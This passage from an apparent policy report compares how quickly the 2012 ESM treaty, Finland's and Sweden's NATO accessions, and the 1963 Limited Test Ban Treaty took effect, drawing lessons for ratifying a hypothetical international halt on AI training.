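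Six states ratified between 26 June and 4 July, around the start of the month in which the fund was due to open. They included Cyprus and Spain, which had both asked for rescues in late June. This bunching suggests that several governments were working to the deadline, and that an earlier deadline might have produced earlier ratifications. Some of the delay was unavoidable, though. Ireland had to pass a separate law before it could ratify, as a minister told the Irish parliament in February.

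The 17 states missed the July target by a wide margin. By 31 July, 13 of them had ratified, but those 13 held only 53% of the capital.

### Why Germany could block the treaty and Estonia could not

Under Article 48, the treaty would enter into force as soon as states with at least 90% of the capital had ratified it. Any state with more than 10% could therefore block it alone. Four states held that much: Germany (27.15%), France (20.39%), Italy (17.91%) and Spain (11.90%). The other 13 states could block it only if at least three of them held out together.

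The treaty returned to the 90% rule used for the EFSF's first guarantees, so Slovakia could no longer delay all the other states as it had in 2011.

The treaty entered into force with 16 members on 27 September, when Germany's deposit raised the ratifying states' share of the fund's capital from 72.67% to 99.81%. Only Estonia had not yet ratified. The treaty reduced the fund's capital if a signatory was missing, so the other members did not have to cover Estonia's €1.3 billion share of the €700 billion total. Estonia ratified on 3 October and became a member the next day, before the fund opened.

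The treaty would have missed its target even if Germany had ratified at the end of June, because Italy did not ratify until 14 September and the treaty would have been short of 90% until then. Germany's constitutional court spent the summer considering the treaty, but if Italy had still ratified on the same date, the German delay added only 13 days. Italy may have seen no reason to hurry while the German case was pending, though the dates alone cannot show whether this was so.

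### The German ruling and the declaration

The Bundestag and the Bundesrat approved the treaty on 29 June 2012, 148 days after signature. According to the published law, they met the two-thirds requirement for constitutional changes. Ten days earlier, the Federal Constitutional Court had ruled that ministers infringed the Bundestag's right to information about the fund (*Successful applications in Organstreit proceedings regarding the "ESM/Euro Plus Pact"*, 2012).

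Opponents asked the court to stop the federal president from signing the law. About 37,000 people had signed a petition questioning the fund, and a poll in early September found that 54% of Germans hoped the judges would block it. The ESM's general counsel remembered the mood at the hearing on 10 July as "very, very tense". The law firm Clifford Chance noted in *German Federal Constitutional Court enables Germany to ratify ESM Treaty* (2012) that it was unusual for the court to hold a public hearing on a temporary injunction. The judges also announced that they would take extra time for a thorough analysis. They had let Germany join the EFSF in June 2010 while they considered its legality, but this time the president waited to sign.

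A court deciding on a temporary injunction normally weighs the harm from granting it against the harm from refusing it. In its ruling of 12 September, which it summarised in *Applications for the issue of temporary injunctions* (2012), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court also made a preliminary assessment of whether the treaty was constitutional, because ratification would create international commitments that Germany could not easily cancel. If the judges had found a high probability that the treaty violated the constitution's protected democratic core, the economic and political harm from delay could not have outweighed it. On that reasoning, urgency alone would not justify ratifying a treaty with a serious constitutional defect, and anyone planning to ratify an AI halt during an emergency would have to reckon with similar arguments in Germany.

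The judges refused to block ratification but set two conditions. First, Germany had to make sure before ratifying that its liability could not exceed its share of the fund's capital, about €190 billion. One article capped each member's liability at its share, but another required the fund to ask the remaining members for more if one failed to pay, without mentioning a limit. The judges thought the cap probably applied there too. Second, the fund's secrecy rules must not stop the Bundestag and Bundesrat from getting the information they needed. Germany also had to declare that it did not wish to be bound by the treaty at all if these reservations proved ineffective.

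Governments agreed on an interpretative declaration rather than rewrite the two passages, because rewriting them would probably have sent the treaty back to the parliaments that had already approved it. Representatives of the signatories met in Brussels on 27 September and confirmed that no member could owe more than its share without its representative's agreement, and that the secrecy rules did not prevent national parliaments from being fully informed. They called these points "an essential basis" for their consent to be bound. Germany ratified the treaty the same day.

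Germany's 238 days consisted of 148 days until parliament voted, another 75 until the court ruled, and 15 more for the declaration and the deposit. The last stage was the quickest because the judges had specified what they wanted and no government objected to it. The court ruled quickly by its own standards, since full rulings can take years, but its decision covered only the injunctions and left the main case for later.

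### Estonia and the emergency vote

The fund's governors normally decide on rescues by mutual agreement, so any member can block a decision by voting against it. The revised treaty lowered the requirement to 85% of the votes cast when the European Commission and the European Central Bank (ECB) both conclude that failing to act urgently would threaten the euro area's economic and financial sustainability. Votes follow capital shares, so the six largest members, with 86.5%, could approve a rescue on their own, while Germany, France and Italy could each still block one alone.

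On 12 March, Estonia's Chancellor of Justice, Indrek Teder, whose office can challenge laws and treaties in court, asked the Supreme Court to find the treaty's emergency voting rule unconstitutional. Estonia could owe the fund up to €1.3 billion, about 8.5% of its annual output, compared with 0.7% for its IMF contribution. Teder argued that parliament should not take on so large an obligation without a say in how the fund used the money, and that Estonia could not block a decision under the emergency rule.

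He also doubted that the rule would save much time. A rescue would still need Germany's vote, and Germany's representative needed approval from the Bundestag. The Supreme Court of Estonia partly agreed. It observed that governments obtain their voting instructions at the same time, so requiring fewer states to agree need not make the decision much faster. The judges concluded that the rule's real purpose was to let the fund act when some members refused or could not decide.

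That argument holds only if the slowest states are among those with a veto. If a small country's parliament is the slowest, as Slovakia's was in 2011, dropping the requirement for its consent saves all the time the others would have spent waiting for it. For the ESM, Teder was probably right, because the largest shareholder also had one of the most demanding parliamentary procedures.

On 12 July the court rejected the challenge by ten votes to nine. It found that the rule interfered with parliament's control of public money, but that the interference was proportionate because a threat to the euro area's stability was also a threat to Estonia. Six of the dissenters wrote that the court had decided "clearly in a rush" and complained that ministers had not supplied a thorough risk analysis. Another dissenter, Jaak Luik, thought the court had been forced into a hurried judgment amid legal confusion.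 If one more justice had sided with the dissenters, Estonia could not have ratified the text as it stood, but the other states still could have.

Estonia ratified the treaty 83 days after the ruling, later than any other member, so it gained little time if the judges did hurry. The court had complicated ratification by suggesting that a ratification law that also changed other statutes should have three parliamentary readings, instead of the two Estonia normally used for treaties.

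### Pringle and the amendment of Article 136

To put the ESM's legality beyond doubt, leaders agreed in December 2010 to add a paragraph to Article 136 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the EU's founding treaties. Under the new paragraph, eurozone countries may establish a stability mechanism, which they can activate if it is indispensable for the stability of the euro area as a whole, and they must attach strict conditions to any assistance.

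EU leaders formally adopted the amendment on 25 March 2011. They used a simplified procedure for revising the treaties, but all 27 EU members still had to ratify it, including those outside the euro. Slovenia ratified first, in October 2011. By mid-November 2012 only the Czech Republic had not ratified, according to the Treaty Database's *European Council Decision amending Article 136*. It did so on 23 April 2013, and the amendment entered into force on 1 May, 768 days after its adoption and seven months after the ESM treaty.

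France, Austria, Ireland and Germany each ratified the treaty and the amendment together on a single day. The amendment took much longer to enter into force, largely because every EU member state had to ratify it, and the last to do so was not a member of the fund. Non-euro states also had less reason to hurry, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the threshold. A 90% rule was never an option for the amendment, because it changed the EU treaties.

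The ESM opened before the amendment meant to support it came into force. Thomas Pringle, a member of the Dáil, Ireland's lower house, had gone to court over this and other points in April 2012. He argued that a permanent rescue fund needed a more extensive change to the EU treaties than the simplified procedure allowed, with referendums where national law required them. The Irish High Court dismissed his case. On appeal, the Supreme Court sent questions to the EU's Court of Justice on 31 July, according to that court's judgment in *Thomas Pringle v Government of Ireland*. Ireland ratified the ESM treaty the next day.

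The EU court fast-tracked the case and heard it with all 27 judges. On 27 November 2012, 119 days after the Irish reference, it ruled for the governments. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-370/12, Pringle*, the court held that the simplified procedure was valid and that the EU's ban on taking on another member's debts did not prohibit the fund. It reasoned partly that the ESM would not guarantee a country's debts, since a government that borrowed from it would still owe its own creditors. The judges also held that eurozone states could set up the fund before the amendment took effect.

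Governments had accepted a legal risk. When the court ruled, the treaty had been in force for two months and the fund had been open for 50 days. A ruling against them would have left them with an institution they had no clear right to operate. They gained about two months by not waiting for the court, and seven by not waiting for the Czech Republic.

### Was this fast?

The treaty was arguably ratified quickly, since it entered into force 238 days after the final signature. A typical investment treaty between two countries takes about two years. In under eight months, 16 countries ratified a €700 billion commitment, although several had hostile voters and one had a pending constitutional case. The last country followed within a week. The fund opened on 8 October 2012, which EU commissioner Olli Rehn said that day was nine months ahead of the original plan.

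However, the treaty took 650 days to enter into force after the decision in principle. Drafting, the abandoned first version and the second negotiation took up 412 of those days, or 63%. Counted from Greece's request for help on 23 April 2010, the total was 888 days. Even if all 17 parliaments had ratified in 60 days, as France's did, that total would still have been nearly two years.

The longer figures overstate the delay in one respect, because governments were not always in a hurry. The crisis seemed to ease in the autumn of 2010, and the EFSF was expected to last until mid-2013. The 293 days from 9 December 2011, when leaders agreed on the last major changes, to entry into force may better measure how quickly governments could act under pressure. At the start of that period, they already had a complete draft and were trying to meet a deadline.

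For an AI halt, the 238-day figure is relevant only if negotiators have already finished a text. The ESM treaty is evidence that writing one can take over a year in a crisis, even among close allies with a shared currency and common institutions. Once they had a text, these governments still needed almost eight months. That would be fast for most treaties, but slow if the danger could grow within weeks.

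### What held the euro area together in the meantime

The EFSF kept lending while parliaments ratified the ESM treaty. It financed programmes for Greece, Ireland and Portugal, and Spain secured approval for its rescue in July 2012. The two funds were designed to overlap, so missing the July target did not leave the eurozone without a lender.

The EFSF was too small to end doubts about the euro's survival. On 26 July 2012, when the German case was still undecided and states holding barely half the ESM's capital had ratified the treaty, ECB president Mario Draghi said that the bank was ready to do "whatever it takes to preserve the euro". Markets reacted immediately, according to the ESM's *Financial milestone*. A week later the ECB announced a plan to buy the bonds of countries in difficulty, and it published the details on 6 September. It could do this under its existing mandate, without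 a vote in any parliament.

The ECB's promise depended on the rescue funds, because it would buy a country's bonds only if that country had accepted the conditions of an EFSF or ESM programme. Even if the treaty had been delayed further, the EFSF could have met this requirement. In its own history, the ESM also argues that two years of work by governments had given Draghi the confidence to make his pledge, though it has an obvious interest in that account.

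Parliaments and courts could spend most of 2012 on the treaty because two existing institutions could act in the meantime. No international body has comparable authority over AI developers. Governments waiting for an AI treaty to enter into force would need a substitute, perhaps national orders to pause training, and each would have to trust the others to enforce theirs.

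## Finland and Sweden join NATO, 2022–2024

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO, the alliance whose members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Within 51 days, 22 of NATO's 30 members had ratified the two accessions, whereas no eurozone state had ratified the ESM treaty in under 60. The ESM's 90% rule prevented a few late ratifiers from holding up the rest, but NATO required every member to ratify, and Turkey and Hungary kept Finland waiting for nine months and Sweden for twenty.

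### Why every member had to ratify

Article 10 of the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO's founding agreement of 1949, lets the members invite another European state to join if they all agree. They do this through an accession protocol, a short treaty that in effect amends the original one. Each member must consent to the protocol because each takes on a duty to defend the newcomer.

Sweden's accession protocol, printed in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol to the North Atlantic Treaty* (2022), has only three articles. It enters into force when every party to the North Atlantic Treaty has notified the US government, which keeps the treaty's records, that it accepts the protocol. NATO's secretary general then invites Sweden to accede, and Sweden becomes a member on the day it deposits its instrument of accession.

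NATO had 30 members in 2022, so each accession protocol needed 30 ratifications. Sweden's ended up needing 31 because Finland joined first. Finland ratified Sweden's protocol on its own first day as a member.

### From the invasion to the signing

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Finland and Sweden had stayed out of military alliances for decades, but they applied together to join NATO on 18 May, 83 days later. NATO leaders invited them on 29 June at a summit in Madrid, a day after Turkey dropped its objection. Accession talks took less than a week, and all 30 allies signed the protocols on 5 July, 131 days after the invasion.

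Countries usually spend years preparing for NATO membership. According to the House of Commons Library's *How do countries join NATO?*, every country that joined between 1999 and 2020 first went through a Membership Action Plan, a programme of political and military reforms. Montenegro entered the programme in December 2009 and joined NATO in June 2017. Finland and Sweden skipped the programme. They already had advanced armed forces that could operate with NATO's, and they had taken part in many NATO missions.

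The allies did not have to write a new treaty, because the draft accession protocols for Finland and Sweden had the same wording as those for earlier members. The secretary general sent the drafts to the allies in May 2022, weeks before the invitation. By contrast, eurozone governments had spent more than a year writing and rewriting the ESM treaty.

The war only partly explains the haste. Chatham House's *Sweden brings benefits for NATO but accession delay raises difficult questions* (2024) contrasts the alliance's rapid offer to Finland and Sweden with its "foot-dragging" over Ukraine and Georgia, which were in greater danger from Russia but much harder to defend.

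### Ratifying on the day of signature

Canada and Denmark delivered their ratifications in Washington on 5 July, hours after the signing in Brussels. Both governments had completed the parliamentary steps beforehand and needed only an executive act to ratify.

Denmark's government needed the consent of its parliament, the Folketing. Foreign minister Jeppe Kofod asked for it on 2 June 2022, and the Folketing gave it on 7 June, 22 days before NATO invited Finland and Sweden to join and 28 days before the protocols were signed. *Folketingsbeslutning om Danmarks ratifikation af protokoller om Finlands og Sveriges tiltrædelse* (Folketinget, 2022) required that representatives of all the allies sign the protocols and that the final wording match the draft in all essentials. If the wording changed, the government would bring the matter back to parliament. Kofod (2022) explained in *Skriftlig fremsættelse*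 that asking early would let Denmark ratify immediately after signature, which might spur other allies to hurry.

Canada's cabinet issued orders on 26 May authorising the foreign minister to ratify. It did so to finish the process within hours instead of the usual months, according to Global News' *Canada ratifies NATO membership bids by Sweden, Finland as Russian assault continues* (2022). The House of Commons voted unanimously in June to support the two bids. Shakil and Scherer reported for Reuters that foreign minister Mélanie Joly also spoke to opposition legislators before ratifying, to make sure they still agreed. The government did not formally table the protocols in Parliament until April 2024, when both were already in force.

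The law required the Folketing to vote, while the Canadian vote expressed political support for something the cabinet could do itself. In both countries, ministers learned of any objections while there was still time to respond.

Iceland ratified on 6 July and Norway on 7 July. They had coordinated with Denmark since the three prime ministers issued a joint statement on 16 May. The United Kingdom ratified on 8 July. It had allowed the usual 21 sitting days of scrutiny for the accessions of Montenegro and North Macedonia, but this time too few sitting days remained before the summer recess, so foreign secretary Liz Truss used the exception in the 2010 Act to ratify without waiting. Truss (2022) told Parliament that applying had exposed Finland and Sweden to a possible Russian response, and that a quick British ratification would encourage other allies to "think radically" about their own timetables.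 The opposition's foreign affairs spokesman supported her.

### The US Senate votes 95–1

President Biden sent the protocols to the US Senate on 11 July 2022, and the Senate approved both accessions on 3 August, 29 days after signature. The Congressional Record's *Vote on Amendment No. 5191* (2022) lists 95 senators in favour and one, Josh Hawley, against, with Rand Paul voting "present". In *Statement on the Senate Ratification*, Biden (2022) called this the fastest Senate process for a NATO protocol since 1981.

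The Senate's leaders also prepared for the vote in May, when Democrat Chuck Schumer and Republican Mitch McConnell met the two countries' leaders and promised them rapid approval. Before the treaty was written, it was therefore already likely to get floor time and a two-thirds majority.

The Senate required the president to certify, before ratifying, that enlargement would not raise the US share of NATO's common budgets or weaken the country's ability to meet its military needs elsewhere. Biden signed the instruments of ratification on 9 August, and the United States deposited them on 18 August, 44 days after the allies signed the accession protocols. It completed ratification before 12 other allies, even though the Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds vote.

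### How the dates are spread

The table shows when each ally finished its parliamentary procedure for Finland's accession and when it ratified. The parliamentary dates come from the NATO Parliamentary Assembly (NATO PA), which brings together legislators from the member countries. The ratification dates come from *Protocol to the North Atlantic Treaty*, the entry for Finland in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. Sweden's dates are the same up to October 2022.

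| Period | Parliaments finished | Running total | States ratified | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–8 July 2022 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 9–31 July 2022 | 12 | 20 | 4 | 9 |
| August 2022 | 4 | 24 | 13 | 22 |
| September 2022 | 4 | 28 | 2 | 24 |
| October 2022 | 0 | 28 | 4 | 28 |
| March–April 2023 | 2 | 30 | 2 | 30 |

Slovakia's parliament became the 28th to approve the accession protocols on 27 September 2022, 84 days after signature. Slovakia, Spain, Portugal and Greece did not deposit their instruments of ratification until October, with Greece last on 14 October, 101 days after signature. Reports that 28 of 30 allies had ratified by the end of September are therefore slightly early.

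Half of the allies had ratified within 37 days. Parliaments moved faster, and 20 of the 30 had finished by the end of July. Once the parliamentary procedure ended, governments took a median of 15 days to complete the paperwork and ratify, and Montenegro took 47. Denmark and Canada show that governments can avoid this delay if they prepare the documents in advance.

### Turkey's terms

Turkey accused both applicants, and Sweden especially, of tolerating groups it considers terrorist. These included the Kurdish militant organisation PKK, the Syrian Kurdish militia YPG, and the network of an exiled cleric whom Turkey blames for a failed coup in 2016. Turkey also wanted an end to restrictions on selling it arms.

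Turkey won its first concessions before NATO invited Finland and Sweden to join. In the *Trilateral Memorandum* (Government of Sweden, 2022), signed in Madrid on 28 June, the two applicants promised not to support the YPG or the network of the cleric Fethullah Gülen, and to crack down on PKK fundraising and recruitment. They also agreed to deal with Turkish extradition requests "expeditiously and thoroughly" and to support Turkish participation in EU defence projects. All three countries confirmed that they had no arms embargoes against one another.

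In return, Turkey agreed only to support the invitation at the Madrid summit. The memorandum did not oblige it to ratify, so Turkey kept its strongest leverage. By the time the allies signed the protocols a week later, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had warned that Turkey's parliament could refuse to approve them if the applicants did not meet his demands. A joint committee to monitor the promises first met on 26 August, by which time 22 allies had ratified.

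In March 2023 Erdoğan announced that he was satisfied with Finland. Turkey's parliament approved Finland's accession on 30 March, with all 276 members present voting in favour (Michigan Public, 2023). Turkey ratified on 4 April.

Sweden had to do more. By the next summit, in Vilnius on 10 July 2023, it had amended its constitution, changed its laws and resumed arms exports to Turkey, according to a joint statement published by NATO (2023). In Vilnius it agreed to hold annual ministerial talks on security and promised to support Turkey's stalled bid to join the EU. Erdoğan agreed to send the Swedish protocol to parliament and work with legislators to get it ratified.

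Turkey's parliament took another 197 days to vote. During that time, Erdoğan linked ratification to the purchase of 40 F-16 fighter jets and upgrade kits from the United States. He also urged Canada and other allies to lift arms embargoes, according to MPR News' *Turkey's parliament votes to let Sweden join NATO* (2024). The Biden administration insisted that the jets were a separate matter, but 29 senators had said in February 2023 that they would not consider the sale until Turkey ratified both accessions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NATO Enlargement to Sweden and Finland* (2024).

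Each side was therefore waiting for the other. Turkey's parliament approved Sweden's accession by 287 to 55 on 23 January 2024, and Turkey ratified on 26 January. The United States approved the $23 billion F-16 sale the same day. Ben Cardin, chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said his consent had been "contingent on Turkish approval of Sweden's NATO membership", as quoted in DW's *US approves sale of F-16 warplanes to Turkey* (2024).

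### Hungary's shifting reasons

Hungary's government sent both protocols to parliament on 14 July 2022 and kept saying it supported them. The ruling party, Fidesz, repeatedly postponed the vote, but Hungary never published a list of demands.

Telex's *Parliament approves Finland's application for NATO membership after eight months of delay* (2023) describes how Hungary's governing parties explained the delay. Their politicians first promised a vote in the autumn session, then cited a public consultation, and later said parliament was too busy with laws needed for an agreement with the EU. At the end of February 2023, the main governing party's parliamentary leader said its members were divided because Finnish and Swedish politicians had "insulted" Hungary by criticising the state of its democracy. A delegation visited both countries and came back satisfied, but parliament voted only on Finland's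 application, approving it on 27 March by 182 to 6. By a Hungarian statistician's count, only 12 of the 2,271 proposals adopted since 2010 had taken longer.

Some opposition politicians and analysts suspected that Hungary wanted the two countries' help in releasing billions in EU funds that the bloc had frozen over rule-of-law concerns. The director of a pro-government think tank told Spike (2023), in *Hungarian parliament approves Finland's bid to join NATO*, that Hungary did not want to decide against Turkey and would not move on Sweden until Turkey had. The dates fit the director's explanation well. Hungary approved Finland's accession the week after a Turkish parliamentary committee had done so, and Sweden's 34 days after the Turkish vote.

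Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson visited Budapest on 23 February 2024, when the two countries signed a deal for Hungary to buy four Swedish Gripen fighter jets. Three days later, Hungary's parliament approved Sweden's accession by 188 votes to 6. The Congressional Research Service says only that the deal may have helped. Hungary was paying for the jets, so they were a smaller gain than Turkey's, but the visit publicly showed respect for Prime Minister Viktor Orbán after months of complaints about Swedish criticism.

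### The same text, 338 days apart

Finland's protocol entered into force on 4 April 2023, the day Turkey ratified it. According to Verdragenbank, Sweden's entered into force on 7 March 2024, the day Hungary ratified it. Each country joined NATO on the day its protocol took effect.

| | Finland | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion to signature | 131 days | 131 days |
| Signature-to-force time | 273 days | 611 days |
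| Trigger-to-force time | 404 days | 742 days |

The same 30 states signed both protocols on the same day, and the texts are identical apart from the applicant's name, so the 338-day difference comes from politics in Turkey and Hungary. Turkey accounts for most of it, since Hungary ratified the Swedish protocol only 41 days after Turkey did. Hungary did not delay Finland's entry, because it ratified the Finnish protocol four days before Turkey.

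Allies usually take about a year to ratify an accession protocol after signing it, according to the House of Commons Library. Finland's and Sweden's protocols were ratified during the largest war in Europe since 1945. Finland's took 273 days, but Sweden's took eight months longer than is typical in peacetime. All 30 allies had to ratify each protocol. If 28 had been enough, both would have been in force after 101 days.

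None of the four votes in Turkey and Hungary was close, and neither government opposed enlargement in principle. They delayed because the other allies badly wanted Finland and Sweden to join, and the urgency that led Canada and Denmark to ratify within hours also let a reluctant ally demand more for its consent. Any country whose ratification was needed for an AI halt would have similar leverage and could ask for unrelated concessions, as Turkey did with the F-16s.

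### Protection during the wait

NATO's promise of collective defence did not cover Finland and Sweden until they joined, so they sought assurances from individual allies before applying.

British prime minister Boris Johnson signed declarations with Finland and Sweden on 11 May 2022, a week before they applied to join NATO. Under the UK government's *UK-Sweden Political Declaration of Solidarity*, each country would help the other on request after a disaster or an attack, in ways that "may include military means". The declaration states that it is not legally binding. DW reported at the time that Johnson did not specify whether Britain would send troops.

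Denmark, Iceland and Norway also gave assurances. On the day of signature, Danish prime minister Mette Frederiksen said these assurances would stand until both countries became members, according to the Norwegian government's *Denmark, Iceland and Norway are ready to ratify Finland and Sweden’s accession* (2022). Biden said the United States was committed to the two countries' security and would work to "deter and confront aggression". The United States and NATO held more exercises with Finland and Sweden. From 5 July, both could attend all meetings of NATO ambassadors, though without a vote, and they received more of the alliance's intelligence.

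The Senate's resolution declared that only a consensus decision by all members, approved under each one's national procedures, would create a commitment to collective defence. If Sweden had been attacked in 2023, each ally would therefore have been free to decide how much to help.

Russia did not attack either country, so the assurances were never tested. They may have helped to deter an attack, but Russia also had most of its army in Ukraine and had largely played down its concerns about the two accessions. Political promises suited the period before accession because a few powerful allies could offer protection without waiting for Turkey or Hungary to ratify. Britain could promise by itself to help defend Sweden, whereas a promise to pause AI training would achieve much less if the other leading developers carried on.

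### Finland votes before the last allies

Finland's parliament also had to approve membership. It did so on 1 March 2023, before either Turkey or Hungary had voted, by 184 votes to 7 (Parliament of Finland, *Parliament approved Finland's accession to NATO by a vote of 184-7*, 2023). It voted then because a general election was due on 2 April, and legislators did not want the last ratifications to arrive while Finland had no settled parliament or government.

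The Finnish parliament's vote gave the president three months to confirm the law, but it did not make Finland a member or put any obligation on Turkey or Hungary. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Finland gives early greenlight to NATO entry*, the deadline limited how long Finland could wait for Sweden, with which it had planned to join. President Sauli Niinistö said he intended to sign as soon as parliament approved the law, but could wait if there were practical reasons. Later that month, Erdoğan agreed to treat Finland separately. The vote may have made that easier by showing that Finland was prepared to go first, though Turkey had always objected more strongly to Sweden.

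The clearest benefit of passing the law early came on 4 April, two days after the Finnish election, when Turkey ratified and Finland deposited its instrument of accession the same day. If Finland's parliament had waited for Turkey and Hungary, the country would have remained outside the alliance until the newly elected members took their seats and passed the law.

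## The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963

The Limited Test Ban Treaty bound rivals, unlike the agreements in the eurozone and NATO cases, which involved allies. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed it in Moscow on 5 August 1963, less than a year after the first two had come close to nuclear war over Cuba. It entered into force 66 days later, on 10 October. Negotiators finished the text in ten days, but their governments had been arguing about a test ban for eight years.

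### What the treaty banned

The parties agreed not to carry out nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. The treaty covers "any other nuclear explosion" as well as weapons tests (National Archives, *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*), so a state could not escape the ban by calling a blast peaceful. Underground explosions remained legal as long as they did not spread radioactive debris beyond the country's borders.

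The treaty did not limit how many weapons a country could build. It set up no inspections or monitoring body, so each government had to watch the others with its own instruments. The treaty has no end date, but a party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests.

### Sixty-six days or five years

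How fast the treaty looks depends on where the count starts.

| Starting point | Days to entry into force |
|---|---|
| Three-power talks open in Geneva, 31 October 1958 | 1,805 |
| First draft of a limited treaty, 27 August 1962 | 409 |
| End of the Cuban missile crisis, late October 1962 | about 350 |
| Talks open in Moscow, 15 July 1963 | 87 |
| Signature, 5 August 1963 | 66 |

The test ban treaty took about a quarter as long to go from signature to entry into force as Finland's NATO protocol, which took 273 days. The times are much closer when counted from the crisis that supposedly caused each agreement, at about 350 days for the test ban and 404 for Finland.

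### From the first proposals to the collapse of the moratorium

Public alarm about radioactive fallout put a test ban on the agenda. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific exposed the crew of a Japanese fishing boat to fallout, and Indian prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru proposed a "standstill agreement" on testing. The Soviet Union proposed a ban in May 1955, but as part of a disarmament plan that would have closed all foreign military bases, which the United States would not accept. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958.

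Serious talks began in 1958. The Soviet Union announced in March that it was halting its tests, and that summer scientists from both sides met in Geneva to study how to detect violations. They concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. The day after they finished their report, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. Negotiations on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October.

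The resulting moratorium lasted almost three years. It rested on parallel announcements rather than a treaty, so any of the three governments could end it at any time. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev did so on 1 September 1961, during a confrontation over Berlin. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks and atmospheric tests the following April. The four countries that then had nuclear weapons, including France, carried out a record 178 tests in 1962, according to Kimball and Boese in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*.

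### The argument over inspections

The main obstacle to a complete ban was that an underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The United States wanted to send inspectors to a sample of suspicious sites. Khrushchev thought they would be spies, and wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was.

For several years the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over how many inspections to allow each year. In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three, against an American proposal of 20, according to TIME. The American figure was based on inspecting a fifth of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961, then said in December 1962 that it might accept two or three. The United States came down to seven in February 1963, and Kennedy was privately willing to consider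 five. The gap was by then as small as two inspections a year, but the two sides did not agree on a number.

Some of the dispute rested on a mistake. After a series of American underground tests in 1958, the US Air Force office that tracked foreign tests concluded that earthquakes resembling small explosions were much more common than the Geneva scientists had thought, so a ban would need more inspections. Soviet negotiators rightly objected to the new figures. The Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but its work was so secret that several years passed before a review found the error.

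Other countries could detect atmospheric tests from outside Soviet territory, for example by sampling the air for radioactive particles, so nobody needed to enter the Soviet Union to enforce a treaty that allowed underground tests. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff made this point in a 1963 memorandum, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian as *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16*. They still thought the Soviet Union could conduct some tests undetected, including an occasional very large one in outer space.

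Allowing underground tests also dealt with an obstacle in Washington. The Joint Chiefs opposed any ban that stopped the United States from testing small weapons underground, and Burr and Montford judge that the Chiefs' opposition in Senate hearings would have doomed such a treaty. An agreement on, say, four inspections a year might therefore have satisfied Khrushchev but failed in the Senate.

Western governments had offered partial bans before. Eisenhower proposed one covering the lower atmosphere in April 1959. Kennedy and British prime minister Harold Macmillan proposed an atmospheric ban without inspections in September 1961, and on 27 August 1962 they submitted full drafts of both a comprehensive treaty and a limited one. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), a small agency less than a year old, had written the limited draft. Moscow rejected all these offers. Goodby, who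 worked on the talks at ACDA, writes in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63* that Soviet leaders thought the United States and Britain would have a technical advantage in underground testing. Both sides also recognised that other countries could develop nuclear weapons by testing underground.

### Ten days in Moscow

On 10 June 1963 Kennedy announced that the three powers would hold high-level talks in Moscow, and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. On 2 July Khrushchev said in East Berlin that he would now accept a ban that did not cover underground tests.

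The talks opened on 15 July. Khrushchev told the American and British envoys, Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham, that he would allow no inspections. Harriman reported that there was "obviously no use arguing point", according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, and the two envoys agreed that day to negotiate a limited ban. They initialled a text on 25 July.

The negotiators could work quickly because they had little left to settle. ACDA's draft was almost a year old, and *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, a history on the Atomic Archive website, notes that years of discussion had greatly narrowed the disagreements. The envoys also kept other subjects out of the treaty. Khrushchev wanted a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Soviet bloc, but the Western side promised only to consult its allies about one. Kennedy controlled the American position himself and often rewrote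 Harriman's daily instructions, so the delegation did not have to wait for agencies in Washington to agree.

### The Senate and the military chiefs

Kennedy sent the treaty to the Senate on 8 August, three days after signature. The Foreign Relations Committee reported in favour on 3 September, after nearly three weeks of hearings. TIME's *Foreign Relations* reported that the full Senate then debated the treaty for eleven days and that the outcome was never seriously in doubt.

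The Joint Chiefs could have made ratification doubtful. They had supported the limited draft in August 1962, but in their July 1963 memorandum they called such a treaty "militarily disadvantageous". According to Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen, cited in a New York Review of Books essay written about seven years later, the chiefs had approved the idea in advance because they assumed that, like other disarmament proposals, it was a diplomatic pose and would never become real. If Sorensen was right, officials' early support for a hypothetical AI halt may be a poor guide to how they would treat one that was about to bind them.

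Defense Secretary Robert McNamara went through the text with the Joint Chiefs point by point, in sessions that took many hours a day for several days. They settled on four criteria:

- The Soviet Union must not have an important technical lead that the treaty would stop the United States from overcoming.
- Successful Soviet cheating must not seriously change the military balance.
- The United States must be able to withdraw without undue delay.
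- If the treaty did not fully meet the first two criteria, it must bring enough benefits elsewhere to compensate.

In the Office of the Historian's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that the United States would be unable to catch up with a probable Soviet lead in very large bombs. They supported ratification anyway, mainly because the treaty might deepen the split between the Soviet Union and China and slow the spread of nuclear weapons. In return they wanted four safeguards: an aggressive programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and better detection of foreign tests.

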